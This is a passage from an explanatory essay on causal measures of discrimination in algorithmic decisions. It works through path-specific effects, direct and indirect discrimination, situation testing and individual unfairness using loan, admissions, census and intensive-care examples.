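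2. Modularity requires S to be one thing and its effects to be others, so that S would stay what it is if the effects changed.
3. Sex and race, as social categories, partly consist of what the graphs show as their effects. That more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman.
4. Changing such an "effect" changes the category itself, and we have no reason to expect the new category to influence decisions as the old one did.
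5. There is therefore no "sex on its own" whose influence we could divide into direct and indirect effects.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which they support with an analogy. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, much as hydrogen is part of water. The belief neither causes people to be Catholic nor results from their being Catholic. Suppose we intervene so that all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a synagogue instead of Sunday Mass. Under modularity, the category "Catholic" would still mean exactly what it did before, which is absurd.

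They also ask why anyone worries about sex discrimination. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and perhaps unkind. But earlobes have no social meaning, so this is not the same sort of wrong as rejecting women. It would become the same sort of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. On this view, the so-called indirect effects of sex make its direct effect objectionable, so an analysis that removes them to isolate the direct effect leaves out the reason for studying it.

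This makes the arrow from race to zip code in the loan graph suspect. If housing segregation helped make race what it is in the United States, then where people can live is not simply a later consequence of their race.

The total effect avoids one part of the problem because it never holds zip code at its old value while changing race. But taken literally, P(ŷ_{s0}) describes a society in which everyone belongs to the disadvantaged group, and it is hard to say what "disadvantaged" would mean there. We can avoid this by moving one applicant at a time into the other group, leaving the rest of society unchanged, and averaging the results. The model gives the same number, since no applicant's equations depend on anyone else's race. We still have to decide which of an applicant's characteristics change with race and which stay the same.

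### Perceived race, components and mechanisms

The most popular reply, proposed by James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is to treat the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race as the cause, rather than race itself, because we can change the perception. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal, and compared how often applicants with similar qualifications got a call back.

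Changing the name on a résumé can measure the direct effect but not the total effect, because it doesn't change the applicant's school or address. Regoli and colleagues make the same point about changing an applicant's declared origin. They also doubt that we can model how people perceive an attribute without first understanding what that attribute means to them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop that doubt into a dilemma. Take a study of whether prosecutors charge black suspects more often than white ones, holding criminal record and social class constant. If the researchers assume that perceiving someone as black involves no beliefs about class or criminal record, they are making a claim about how people think that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible. If they accept that it does involve such beliefs but remove them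 from the comparison, they are no longer measuring the whole effect of perceived race. They have decided, usually without saying so, which parts of that effect would be unfair to act on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state and defend a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires, not to give up empirical tests of discrimination.

A different reply, from Maya Sen and Omar Wasow in 2016, is to treat race as a cluster of components and intervene on those. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists this approach beside perceived race as one of the main proposals. In the loan example, the effect of a good zip code is 20 percentage points for a disadvantaged applicant and 40 for an advantaged one. We can understand this effect without imagining a change of race. But it is an effect of zip code, and to connect it to race we need the disputed arrow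 again.

The boundaries between the components are also unclear. In a comment under the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a reader imagines an employer who rejects applicants with black-sounding names. The employer rejects Jamal and passes Jake, whether the applicant is white or black. If we count the name as part of "everything else" and hold it constant, the effect of race disappears.

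The post quotes a puzzle by Lily Hu about the résumé experiment. Jamal is a black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly black school. Hu asks whether his white counterpart is a Greg with 3.7 at the same school, a Greg with 3.9 there (because white pupils at that school get better grades), or a Greg with 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby. PC fairness can at least distinguish these Gregs. Changing race along the direct path only gives the first Greg, letting the change also affect grades gives the second, and letting it affect the choice of school as well gives the third. The formula doesn't settle which Greg Jamal should be compared with, because that is a moral question.

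The reply best suited to automated decisions is to read the model as a description of mechanisms. Wu and colleagues replace the equation for the decision with the predictor itself, a function that takes S and the other features as inputs. If the predictor is software, anyone with access can change the entry for race and run it again. The meaning of race doesn't have to stay the same after the change, because the result describes how this program treats applicants today. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that we still need an account of race to say why the result matters. That is fair, but it does not make the result meaningless.

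The arrows from race to zip code and income are harder to defend in this way, because they don't represent a program that we could run again. In the loan model, U_Z represents everything apart from race that affects where a person lives, and a constructivist can reasonably ask what that is. We need an answer to defend the total effect, because 22 of its 38 percentage points disappear if zip code and income stay as they would be in group 0.

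## Direct and indirect discrimination: some paths, whole population

The other 16 points are the lender's direct discrimination. Zhang and colleagues define direct discrimination as the effect of S on the decision along the single arrow S → Ŷ, and indirect discrimination as the effect along all causal paths that pass through at least one redlining attribute. Both are averages over the whole population, so O is empty. If π_d contains only the direct arrow and π_i contains the paths through redlining attributes, the PCE gives

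Direct discrimination = P(ŷ_{s1|π_d, s0|π̄_d}) − P(ŷ_{s0})

Indirect discrimination = P(ŷ_{s1|π_i, s0|π̄_i}) − P(ŷ_{s0})

Apart from the notation, these are the 2017 definitions. In the loan example, with 0 as the reference value, we get:

| Path along which S acts as 1 | Approval rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | – |
| race → loan | 0.2 + 0.4(0.3) + 0.3(0.4) = 0.44 | 0.16 |
| race → zip code → loan | 0.1 + 0.2(0.7) + 0.3(0.4) = 0.36 | 0.08 |
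| race → income → loan | 0.1 + 0.2(0.3) + 0.3(0.6) = 0.34 | 0.06 |

The direct discrimination is 0.16. This is how much the approval rate of disadvantaged applicants would rise if someone told the bank that they belonged to the other group. The indirect discrimination is 0.08, which is how much the rate would rise if they had the same mix of zip codes as the advantaged group. Zhang and colleagues call the 0.06 that comes through income "explainable" and count it as neither kind of discrimination.

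The 2017 and 2019 papers use the same effects but test them slightly differently. In the 2017 paper, there is discrimination if the effect exceeds τ when S changes from s0 to s1 or from s1 to s0. PC fairness uses the absolute value of the effect. Suppose the earlier lender, which rewards good zip codes only for the advantaged group, gives a reward of 0.2. The effect along the zip code path is then 0 in one direction and −0.08 in the other. Neither exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the 2017 test finds no indirect discrimination, while PC fairness finds it when the reference value is 1.

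### Two meanings of "indirect"

Pearl had already defined a "natural direct effect" and a "natural indirect effect" in 2001. The natural direct effect is identical to direct discrimination. Pearl describes it as a literal translation of a criterion from an American appeals court. The court said in 1996 that the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different "and everything else had been the same".

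The natural indirect effect differs from indirect discrimination because it changes S along every mediated path, whether or not the mediators are justifiable. In the loan example it is 0.14, which includes the 0.06 through income.

Pearl gives a practical reason to want this number. If the law forbids employers to ask about gender, and nothing else reveals it, any gender gap that remains in hiring must come from mediated paths. Similarly, a lender that cannot see race has to apply one rule to everybody. If our lender uses its present rule for group 0, the gap in approval rates falls from 38 points to 14, the natural indirect effect. If it uses its rule for group 1, the gap falls only to 22 points.

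Indirect discrimination is narrower, but it can still include paths that contain a justified attribute. Suppose that income influences where people can afford to live, so that the graph has an extra arrow from income to zip code. The path race → income → zip code → loan then counts as indirect discrimination, while race → income → loan does not. (Income would then need two values at once, which can make the effect impossible to compute from data.)

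### Why the effects do not add up

The three effects in the table sum to 0.30, but the total effect is 0.38. The missing 0.08 comes from the product 0.2SZ in the lender's rule. A good zip code adds 0.2 for members of group 0, and the product adds another 0.2 for members of group 1. Changing S along the zip code path alone gives 40% of applicants a better zip code, but the lender still treats them as members of group 0. If S changes only along the direct path, those applicants keep their poor zip codes. They receive the extra 0.2 only when S changes along both paths, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the total effect.

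The same product makes the direct effect depend on the reference value. Being treated as advantaged is worth 0.1 to an applicant with a poor zip code and 0.3 to one with a good zip code. The direct effect is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how common each kind of zip code is under the reference value:

- With 0 as the reference value, 30% have a good zip code, and the effect is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16.
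- With 1 as the reference value, 70% have a good zip code, and the effect has size 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24. (Its sign is negative, since S now changes from 1 to 0.)

Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect in one direction minus the indirect effect in the opposite direction. In the loan example, the direct effect from 0 to 1 is 0.16 and the natural indirect effect from 1 to 0 is −0.22, so the total is 0.16 − (−0.22) = 0.38. We can also swap the roles of the direct and indirect effects. The table shows the effect sizes under each convention.

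| Reference value | Direct | Zip code | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for all paths | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 1 for all paths | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0 for the direct path, 1 for the others | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 1 for the direct path, 0 for the others | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The last two rows have the right sum, but they assign the interaction to different paths. Both 42% and 63% are therefore correct figures for the share of the gap in approval rates that direct discrimination accounts for. I would not trust either figure unless the reference value is reported with it.

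Zhang and colleagues warn that direct and indirect discrimination may not add up to the effect along both sets of paths together. Here they add up to 0.24, but changing S along both the direct path and the zip code path gives an effect of 0.32. An auditor who wants to measure the total unfair influence therefore has to put both sets of paths into π and calculate a new PCE.

According to *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, direct and indirect effects can safely be added when the equation for the outcome has separate terms for the protected attribute, the mediators and the common causes, with no products between them.

 

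That 2025 paper, on race and outcomes in intensive care, tests its data for such products before interpreting the effects. The test comes from *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), which adds an interaction term to the decomposition and recommends the simpler sum only if that term does not differ significantly from zero.

### Conditioning on the group

The grid lists direct and indirect discrimination a second time with O = {S}. That version comes from Zhang and Bareinboim, whose "counterfactual direct effect" is

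P(ŷ_{s1, W_{s0}} | s) − P(ŷ_{s0} | s)

Here W stands for all the mediators, and s is the group people actually belong to. The counterfactual indirect effect swaps the two values of S in the first term.

To see what difference the condition makes, let c be the values of the common causes of S and the other variables. If the data include all of these common causes, the direct effect in the whole population is

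Σ_{w,c} [P(ŷ | s1, w, c) − P(ŷ | s0, w, c)] × P(w | s0, c) × P(c)

For members of group s, the formula is the same except that P(c | s) replaces P(c). The two versions therefore average the same effects but can weight them differently. If S has no common cause with the other variables, the weights are equal and so are the results. This is why the loan example gives 0.16 and 0.08 in both versions.

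In the teacher example, the direct effect depends on the weights. Class level influences firing only through the direct arrow, so the direct effects are those already found, 8.6 points for all teachers and 2.85 points for those who actually have low-level classes.

PC fairness recovers the counterfactual direct effect exactly. Whether it recovers the indirect effect depends on which paths π contains. Zhang and Bareinboim include every mediated path, as Pearl does, while Wu and colleagues describe π_i as the paths through redlining attributes. In the loan example, the indirect effect is 0.14 under the first choice and 0.08 under the second. The formula can express both, but they are different notions with the same name.

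### The Adult and Dutch census data

Zhang and colleagues tested their definitions on two datasets. The first was Adult, a standard set of US census records, with sex as the protected attribute and high or low income as the "decision". They reduced every attribute to two values and learned the causal graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which infers arrows by testing which attributes are statistically independent given others. They also imposed a rough time order, with sex, age, race and native country first, education and marital status next, and everything else last. Marital status was the redlining attribute, and the threshold τ was 0.05, which they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation from 1975.

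The second dataset was the Dutch census of 2001, with 60,421 records. Occupation was the decision variable, and marital status was again the redlining attribute.

| Dataset | Direct discrimination against women | Indirect discrimination against women |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Dutch census | 0.220 | 0.001 |

By their criterion, the Adult data contain indirect but no direct discrimination, and the Dutch data contain direct but no indirect discrimination. The more lenient threshold of 0.1 that Wu and colleagues used in 2019 would lead to the same conclusions.

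The numbers are less solid as evidence about the two countries. Whether a person in a census has a high income depends on many decisions by employers and by that person, not on a single decision. Reducing each attribute to two values also discards information. For instance, if sex influences income through fine differences in education, a two-level education variable will miss some of that influence, and the analysis may attribute it to the direct arrow.

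Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the discrimination with a method that changes the probability of a high income, given its direct causes, as little as possible while keeping every effect at or below τ. In the altered Adult data, the direct effect was 0.013 and the indirect effect was 0.049, just under τ. They also trained four kinds of classifier on altered data. The effects in the classifiers' predictions all stayed at or below τ, and accuracy fell from about 82% to between 80.5% and 81.3%. Deleting the column for sex would have removed the direct effect, but this was the smaller of the two effects in the Adult data.

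### Pulse oximeters and ventilation

A more recent application concerns pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from outside the body. They tend to overestimate it for patients with dark skin, so doctors may not notice that such a patient needs help with breathing. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how race affects invasive ventilation along the path race → oxygen measurements → ventilation. It uses 37,222 intensive care admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV).

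Their calculation starts with race set to "Black" along every path, then changes it to "White" along the oxygen path only. They report the result with the sign reversed, so a positive number means that black patients receive more ventilation because of their oxygen measurements.

| Data | Effect on the share of patients ventilated | Effect on the duration of ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | −0.21 percentage points | +2.3 hours |
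| MIMIC-IV | −0.46 percentage points | +7.4 hours |

The effect on whether patients receive ventilation is very small. The researchers suggest that doctors may use other information to decide this, though bias could also act through something the data do not include. The effect on duration is larger, especially in Boston.

The graph separates the oxygen measurements from other mediators, such as laboratory results and vital signs. When the researchers ignored those other mediators, the apparent effect grew and in some cases changed direction. This supports choosing individual paths instead of combining all mediators into one indirect effect.

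But the oxygen path includes the oximeter's reading, the more accurate measurement from arterial blood, and the difference between them, so it does not isolate the device's error. If black and white patients differ in their real oxygen levels, the estimate includes that difference too, and doctors ought to respond to it. The estimate also assumes that the oxygen measurements share no hidden common cause with the other mediators. This is a strong assumption in intensive care, where a sudden deterioration can affect nearly every measurement at once.

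### "Direct" depends on the graph

Pearl defines a direct effect as the influence that no other variable in the model mediates. The direct effect measured for the same lender can therefore change depending on which mediators the analyst includes.

| Mediators in the graph | Direct effect of race on approval |
|---|---|
| Zip code and income | 0.16 |
| Zip code only | 0.22 |
| Income only | 0.32 |
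| None | 0.38 |

The lender behaves the same way in every row. Leaving out income moves the 0.06 from the income path into the direct effect, so a legitimate influence looks like direct discrimination.

Adding mediators has the opposite effect. A loan officer has to learn an applicant's race from something, perhaps a name, a face or a box on a form. If we draw the name as a mediator, race → loan becomes race → name → loan. The résumé experiments measured the direct effect of race by changing the name. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), which audits AI résumé screeners, instead treats the name as a redlining attribute, so the name's influence is indirect. That influence still counts as discrimination if we label the new mediator as unjustified, but it drops out of both measures if we label the mediator as justified.

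The results also depend on whether a variable is treated as a mediator. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, analysed a revised version of the Adult data under two graphs. In one, education shares a common cause with sex, and working hours are the only mediator. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounts for about 16 of those points. In the other, native country and "relationship" (a person's role in the household) share a common cause with sex, and working hours and occupation are the mediators. The gap is then about 17 points, but the direct effect is close to zero and almost the whole gap is spurious.

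The second graph is hard to defend because the values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", which depend on a person's sex. If we draw an arrow from sex to relationship instead, much of the supposedly spurious gap could become an indirect effect. A user could not have detected this problem from the calculation alone.

For software, we have a good reply to the objection, because a program has a definite list of inputs and we can draw exactly those. The direct arrow then means that the program reads S, and the direct effect measures how much reading S changes its decisions. The reply does not work for the Adult data or for most human decisions, because we don't know everything that influenced them. In those cases, the direct effect is whatever remains after we account for the mediators we happened to measure.

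### Who decides which paths are unfair?

In the loan example, whether the lender passes can depend on which mediators we label as redlining attributes. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. If we label only zip code, the indirect effect is 0.08, and if we label only income, it is 0.06, so the lender passes in either case. If we label both, the effect is 0.14 and the lender fails.

Researchers have disagreed in this way about the Adult data. Zhang and colleagues treat the influence of marital status as discrimination. They also mention a 2011 study in which the closely related attribute "relationship" explains part of the gap between men and women. In the second graph of Berarducci and colleagues, "relationship" produces a gap that is not an effect of sex.

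Approaches also differ in which paths they accept by default. Zhang and colleagues accept a mediated path unless it contains a redlining attribute. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a policy that removes every effect of the protected attribute except along paths that the user lists. An attribute that nobody has considered is therefore acceptable under the first approach but not the second.

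*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) presents institutions' ability to decide which paths are admissible as a feature of path-specific fairness. But a bank that classifies its own attributes has an interest in the result.

Simpler measures also depend on a choice about which paths are unfair, but they leave that choice implicit. In the loan graph, anyone who condemns the whole gap in approval rates treats every path as unfair, including the one through income, while testing only for direct discrimination treats every mediated path as fair. PC fairness at least requires the analyst to write the choice down, so a critic can change it and repeat the calculation.

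Discrimination law makes similar distinctions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, match three American legal ideas to causal paths:

- **Disparate treatment** is the use of the protected attribute itself in a decision. It corresponds to the direct path.
- **Disparate impact** occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group, even unintentionally. It corresponds to indirect forms of discrimination.
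- **Business necessity** can justify a practice despite its impact, for example because it is relevant to the job. It corresponds to the paths that we leave out of π.

The match is only approximate. A lender that deliberately uses zip codes to exclude black applicants is treating them differently because of their race, but on the graph the effect is indirect. Yu and colleagues explain that a disparate impact case begins with a difference in outcomes, commonly assessed with the four-fifths rule. That difference can include a spurious effect, which does not travel along any causal path from S.

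A claim of business necessity also has to be justified. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, describe a standard that a practice meets only if no less discriminatory practice achieves the same utility. In European law, the corresponding idea is "objective justification", which *FairPFN* (2025) links to a test of proportionality. Plečko and Bareinboim propose measuring how much less accurate a predictor becomes when we block a particular path. In the loan example, blocking the zip code path would not make predictions of repayment less accurate, because zip code adds no information once the lender knows the applicant's income. A claim that the lender needs zip codes to predict repayment would therefore fail.

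PC fairness doesn't limit how much influence the allowed paths may carry. A lender that approved applicants with probability 0.05 + 0.9M would have no direct or indirect discrimination, since it considers only income. But the effect of race on approval through income would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while its effect on repayment through income is only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that an allowed path should carry the same effect to the prediction as it does to the true outcome. The lender that exaggerates income would violate this rule. The argument about zip codes would also matter less. Race has no effect on repayment through zip code in the example, so even if we allowed that path, its effect on approval would have to fall from 0.08 to zero.

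## Direct and indirect discrimination for subgroups and individuals

The direct effect of 0.16 in the loan example is a weighted average of 0.10 for poor zip codes and 0.30 for good ones, so it does not describe any particular applicant. To find the separate effects, we keep the same paths in π and add more facts to O.

### Group direct discrimination

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, look for direct discrimination inside subgroups. They divide the data into cells of people who share certain features b, and compare the two groups within each cell:

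ΔP|b = P(ŷ | s1, b) − P(ŷ | s0, b)

The calculation is easy because both terms are observed rates, but choosing the features is difficult. In the paper's invented example, gender influences which major people apply for at a university, and gender, major and test score may all influence admission. Test scores are unrelated to gender.

| Test score | Major | Women applying | Men applying | Admission rate for both |
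|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Computer science | 450 | 150 | 20% |
| Low | Electrical engineering | 150 | 450 | 40% |
| High | Computer science | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| High | Electrical engineering | 100 | 300 | 70% |

The university treats men and women with the same major and test score identically. But when we group applicants by test score alone, it admits 25% of low-scoring women and 35% of low-scoring men, and the gap among high scorers is also 10 percentage points. These gaps arise because most women applied for computer science, which admits fewer people.

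To rule out such mistakes, Zhang and colleagues require the features to form a "block set". A block set B meets two conditions:

1. If we delete the arrow S → Ŷ from the graph, B blocks every remaining path between S and the decision.
2. B contains nothing that the decision influences.

The paths in the first condition include ones whose arrows point in different directions. Holding a mediator or a common cause fixed blocks a path that runs through it. A path on which two arrows meet head to head is already blocked, and holding fixed the variable where they meet, or anything that variable influences, opens it. Holding more features fixed can therefore make a comparison worse.

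The second condition excludes features that reveal the decision. For example, the lender approved everyone who has already received a loan, so comparing approval rates within that group would never show discrimination.

In the loan graph, zip code and income together are a block set, but neither is a block set on its own. With cells based only on zip code, the gap is 0.16 for poor zip codes and 0.36 for good ones. Both figures are 0.06 too high because the two groups still differ in income.

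A graph can have several block sets, and they can disagree. In the university's graph, major is a block set, and so is major together with test score. Zhang and colleagues give a second set of admission rates to show why we need to check both:

| Major | Test score | Women admitted | Men admitted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Low | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| Computer science | High | 50% | 40% | −10 |
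| Electrical engineering | Low | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| Electrical engineering | High | 60% | 50% | −10 |

The university favours men among weak applicants and women among strong ones. These gaps cancel, so the overall admission rates for men and women are nearly equal within each major, at about 38% in one and 47% in the other.

We only need to examine one block set, the set Q of all direct causes of the decision except S. Zhang and colleagues prove that Q is always a block set, and that the gap in a cell of any other block set is a weighted average of gaps in the cells of Q. In computer science, 60% of applicants have a low score, so the gap for the whole major is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4 points. If the gap in every cell of Q is within the tolerance, so is the gap in every cell of every other block set.

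### Group gaps in the census data

In the Adult data, the direct effect is small for the whole population, but the gap varies widely between cells. Here Q contains all the other features and divides the data into 376 non-empty cells, in which the gap ranges from −0.85 to 0.67. Men are ahead by more than 0.05 in 90 cells, and women in 49.

I suspect the most extreme gaps come from cells with very few people. When Zhang and colleagues changed individual decisions until the gap in every cell was within 0.05, they had to alter only 790 of the 65,123 records. In the Dutch data, Q consists of education and age, and men are ahead in all 12 cells, by 0.062 to 0.435. The same procedure altered 8,838 of the 60,421 records in that dataset.

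To allow for small samples, they also propose a weaker test, which requires only a chosen share of the gaps to be within τ. They estimate this share with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a lower bound from the mean and standard deviation of the gaps. For Adult, the bound is that at least about 26% of the gaps are smaller than 0.15. This is far below the actual share, since the gaps in 237 of the 376 cells (63%) are within even 0.05.

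The experiments better support the warning about block sets. An older method removes the gaps within cells formed by one attribute at a time, but no single attribute is a block set in either the Adult or the Dutch dataset. After Zhang and colleagues applied this method, 97 of the Adult cells and 4 of the 12 Dutch cells still showed discrimination.

### The formula does not quite return the group measure

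Wu and colleagues recover group direct discrimination by putting Q into O and only the direct path into π. They leave S out of O, and this changes the result. Take the cell Z = 1 and M = 1, where the original measure is 0.30. With 0 as the reference value, the PCE is:

1. Two ninths of the people in the cell have S = 0. Their zip codes and incomes are already what they would be under do(S = 0), so their direct effect is 0.30.
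2. The other seven ninths have S = 1. The PCE gives them the zip codes they would have had under do(S = 0). With the threshold equations, only three in seven would still have a good one, so their average direct effect is 3/7 × 0.30 + 4/7 × 0.10 = 0.186.
3. The average for the whole cell is 2/9 × 0.30 + 7/9 × 0.186 = 0.211.

| Cell | Original measure | PCE, O = {Z, M} | PCE, with S = 0 added |
|---|---|---|---|
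| Poor zip code, either income | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good zip code, low income | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Good zip code, high income | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

If 1 is the reference value, the effects are correct for the cells with good zip codes, but for those with poor zip codes their sizes are 0.19 and 0.17 instead of 0.10.

The discrepancy also makes the measure harder to calculate. The original can be calculated from observed rates alone, while the PCE in the third column depends on the structural equations. The alternative equation for zip codes fits the same data but changes the figure from 0.21 to 0.14.

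Adding S = s0 to the known facts solves both problems. Everyone in the cell then already has the features they would have under the reference value, and the PCE reduces to P(ŷ | s1, q) − P(ŷ | s0, q), as in the original. The same correction works for the other block sets. Without it, the two measures agree only in special cases, such as when S does not affect the features in Q or when the direct effect is the same in every cell.

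### Individual direct discrimination and situation testing

Courts and regulators in the United States and Europe have long used situation testing. After someone complains, investigators send pairs of testers through the same process, such as applying for a job. The testers in each pair have equivalent qualifications but belong to different groups. If the employer treats them differently, this suggests discrimination.

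Someone who has only a dataset can look for similar people in the records instead. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses the causal graph to decide who is similar. *Anti-discrimination learning* (Zhang and Wu, 2017) illustrates the method with a woman who applied for computer science with a score of B and was rejected. Her record also lists her height and weight, both low. Height and weight don't affect admission, so her best match is a tall, heavy man with the same major and score, whom the university admitted. Counting all mismatched features other than sex would instead match her with a woman who had a score of A and a man who applied for electrical engineering, since each differs from her in one feature.

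The method therefore compares people only on the direct causes of the decision. The distance between two people with features q and q′ is

Σ_k (effect on the decision of changing feature k from q_k to q′_k) × (difference between q_k and q′_k)

Each effect comes from an intervention that changes one feature and keeps the others fixed. In the loan example, a different zip code adds 0.2 to the distance from a disadvantaged applicant, and a different income adds 0.3. A difference in whether the two people would repay adds nothing, because the lender's decision does not depend on it.

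With enough data, we could restrict the comparison to people who match the complainant on every feature x. The measure is then ΔP|x, the group measure applied to the smallest possible subgroups. Zhang and Wu report that it equals ΔP|q, where q contains the complainant's values for the direct causes of the decision, so the remaining features make no difference. This equality assumes no hidden common causes.

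Wu and colleagues express individual direct discrimination by putting S and all the features into O. The result equals ΔP|x as long as the reference value is the person's actual group. It also equals the corrected group measure, so the two rows of the table now measure the same thing in a model without hidden common causes.

For a program, running it again with a different entry for race gives the number without any search for similar people.

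### Individual indirect discrimination

Comparing people in the same cell cannot reveal indirect discrimination, because they all have the same zip code, and the effect reaches the decision through the zip code. In 2017, Zhang and Wu listed group and individual indirect discrimination among the open problems. They doubted that path-specific effects would help, since an effect within a subgroup may be impossible to compute from data.

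In PC fairness, the definition is simple. O contains S and all the features, and π contains the paths through redlining attributes. Consider an applicant with S = 0, a poor zip code and a high income, whose chance of approval is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. As in the earlier calculation for disadvantaged applicants with a poor zip code, the change along the zip code path gives 4/7 of them a good one. The changed rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.514, and the individual indirect discrimination is 0.114. Knowing the applicant's income makes no difference here, because it adds the same amount to both rates. The table covers every kind of disadvantaged applicant:

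| Zip code | Income | Share of disadvantaged applicants | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low | 42% | 0.10 | 0.114 |
| Poor | High | 28% | 0.10 | 0.114 |
| Good | Low | 18% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Good | High | 12% | 0.30 | 0 |
| All | All | 100% | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Applicants with good zip codes face the most direct discrimination and no indirect discrimination. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender passes the population test for indirect discrimination but fails the individual test for 70% of disadvantaged applicants. For direct discrimination, the lender fails the population test but narrowly passes the individual test for the same 70%.

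The indirect column is less certain than the direct one. If we use the alternative equation for zip codes, the effect is 0.2 for every disadvantaged applicant with a poor zip code and −0.2 for every one with a good zip code. The average is still 0.08. We cannot tell from the data which column is right, so we can determine only a range for an individual's indirect effect.

PC fairness can also express group indirect discrimination, which Wu and colleagues do not list. For disadvantaged applicants with a high income, whatever their zip code, the effect through zip code is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

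### Is "individual" the right word?

Žliobaitė illustrated direct discrimination with a "twin test", in which identical twins who differ only in gender should receive the same prediction. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) point out that such twins are a counterfactual. The people we compare in a dataset are unrelated people whose entries happen to match.

The "individual" PCE is likewise an average over everyone who shares the recorded features. Suppose 1,000 applicants have S = 0, a poor zip code and a high income. Under the threshold equations, 571 of them would have a good zip code if race acted as 1 along the zip code path. Their approval threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, so the lender would approve about 114 more of them. The decision would stay the same for the other 886. The 0.114 is the share of these applicants who lose a loan through the effect of race on zip code, and we don't know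 which applicants those are.

An applicant who complains usually also knows that the lender rejected them. The lender rejects 600 of the 1,000 applicants, including all 114 who would otherwise have been approved, so the probability that a rejected applicant would otherwise have been approved is 114/600, or 19%. PC fairness does not allow O to include the decision, so it gives this applicant the lower figure. I would call the measure "profile-level" instead of "individual" because it depends on which features someone chose to record.

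### The probability of individual unfairness

An average can also conceal effects in opposite directions. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, therefore ask how often the decision would change at all. Their "probability of individual unfairness" (PIU) is

PIU = P(Ŷ_{s0} ≠ Ŷ_{s1|π, s0|π̄})

If the PIU is zero, changing S along the unfair paths changes nobody's decision, and the PCE is zero for every possible o. But a PCE of zero for every o does not imply that the PIU is zero. In the loan example, the average effect through zip code is 0.08 under both equations for zip codes. The PIU is 0.08 under the threshold equation, where no one loses a loan, but 0.20 under the alternative, where 14% of people gain a loan and 6% lose one.

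We cannot estimate the PIU from data because it depends on both decisions for the same person. Chikahara and colleagues instead derive an upper limit from the two approval rates. If p0 is the reference rate and p1 is the changed rate, then

PIU ≤ 2 × [p1(1 − p0) + (1 − p1)p0]

The expression in square brackets is what the PIU would be if the two decisions were independent. The method trains a classifier with a penalty on this expression, which makes the upper bound on the PIU small, and therefore the PIU too.

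However, the limit is close to zero only when both rates are close to 0 or both are close to 1. For the lender in the loan example, it is 0.88. For a lender that approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, the PIU through zip code is zero, but p0 and p1 are both 0.4, so the limit is 0.96. A strong enough penalty would push even this lender towards approving everyone or no one. Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too severe, but argue that it reduces accuracy only slightly in practice.

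The results on the Adult data make me doubt that. Accuracy was 83.2% without any fairness constraint, 81.2% with Nabi and Shpitser's constraint on the average effect, and 75.2% with the new penalty. About three quarters of the people in these data have low incomes, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate as the one trained with the new penalty.

The experiments confirm the problem that the PIU is meant to solve. On artificial data, where the true equations are known, Nabi and Shpitser's constraint brought the average effect close to zero, but the PIU stayed well above zero. Chiappa and Gillam's method, which is meant to ensure fairness for individuals, left large differences between people with different features. It assumes that each background factor is added to the rest of its equation, and these data violated that assumption.

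### Situation testing with adjusted features

Ordinary situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same salary. If being a woman lowered her salary, these men are arguably not her equals. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) trace this objection to Kohler-Hausmann and address it by adjusting the woman's features before looking for men to compare her with.

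In their example, a bank approves an applicant if salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. It does not consider gender, but gender affects both salary and balance. A woman with a salary of $35,000 complains about a rejection. The method works as follows:

1. Use the structural equations to calculate what her features would be if she were a man. Her salary becomes $50,796, and her balance nearly doubles.
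2. Find the k women most similar to her as she is.
3. Find the k men most similar to her male counterfactual.
4. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's. A difference above the tolerance, here zero, suggests discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether it could be chance.

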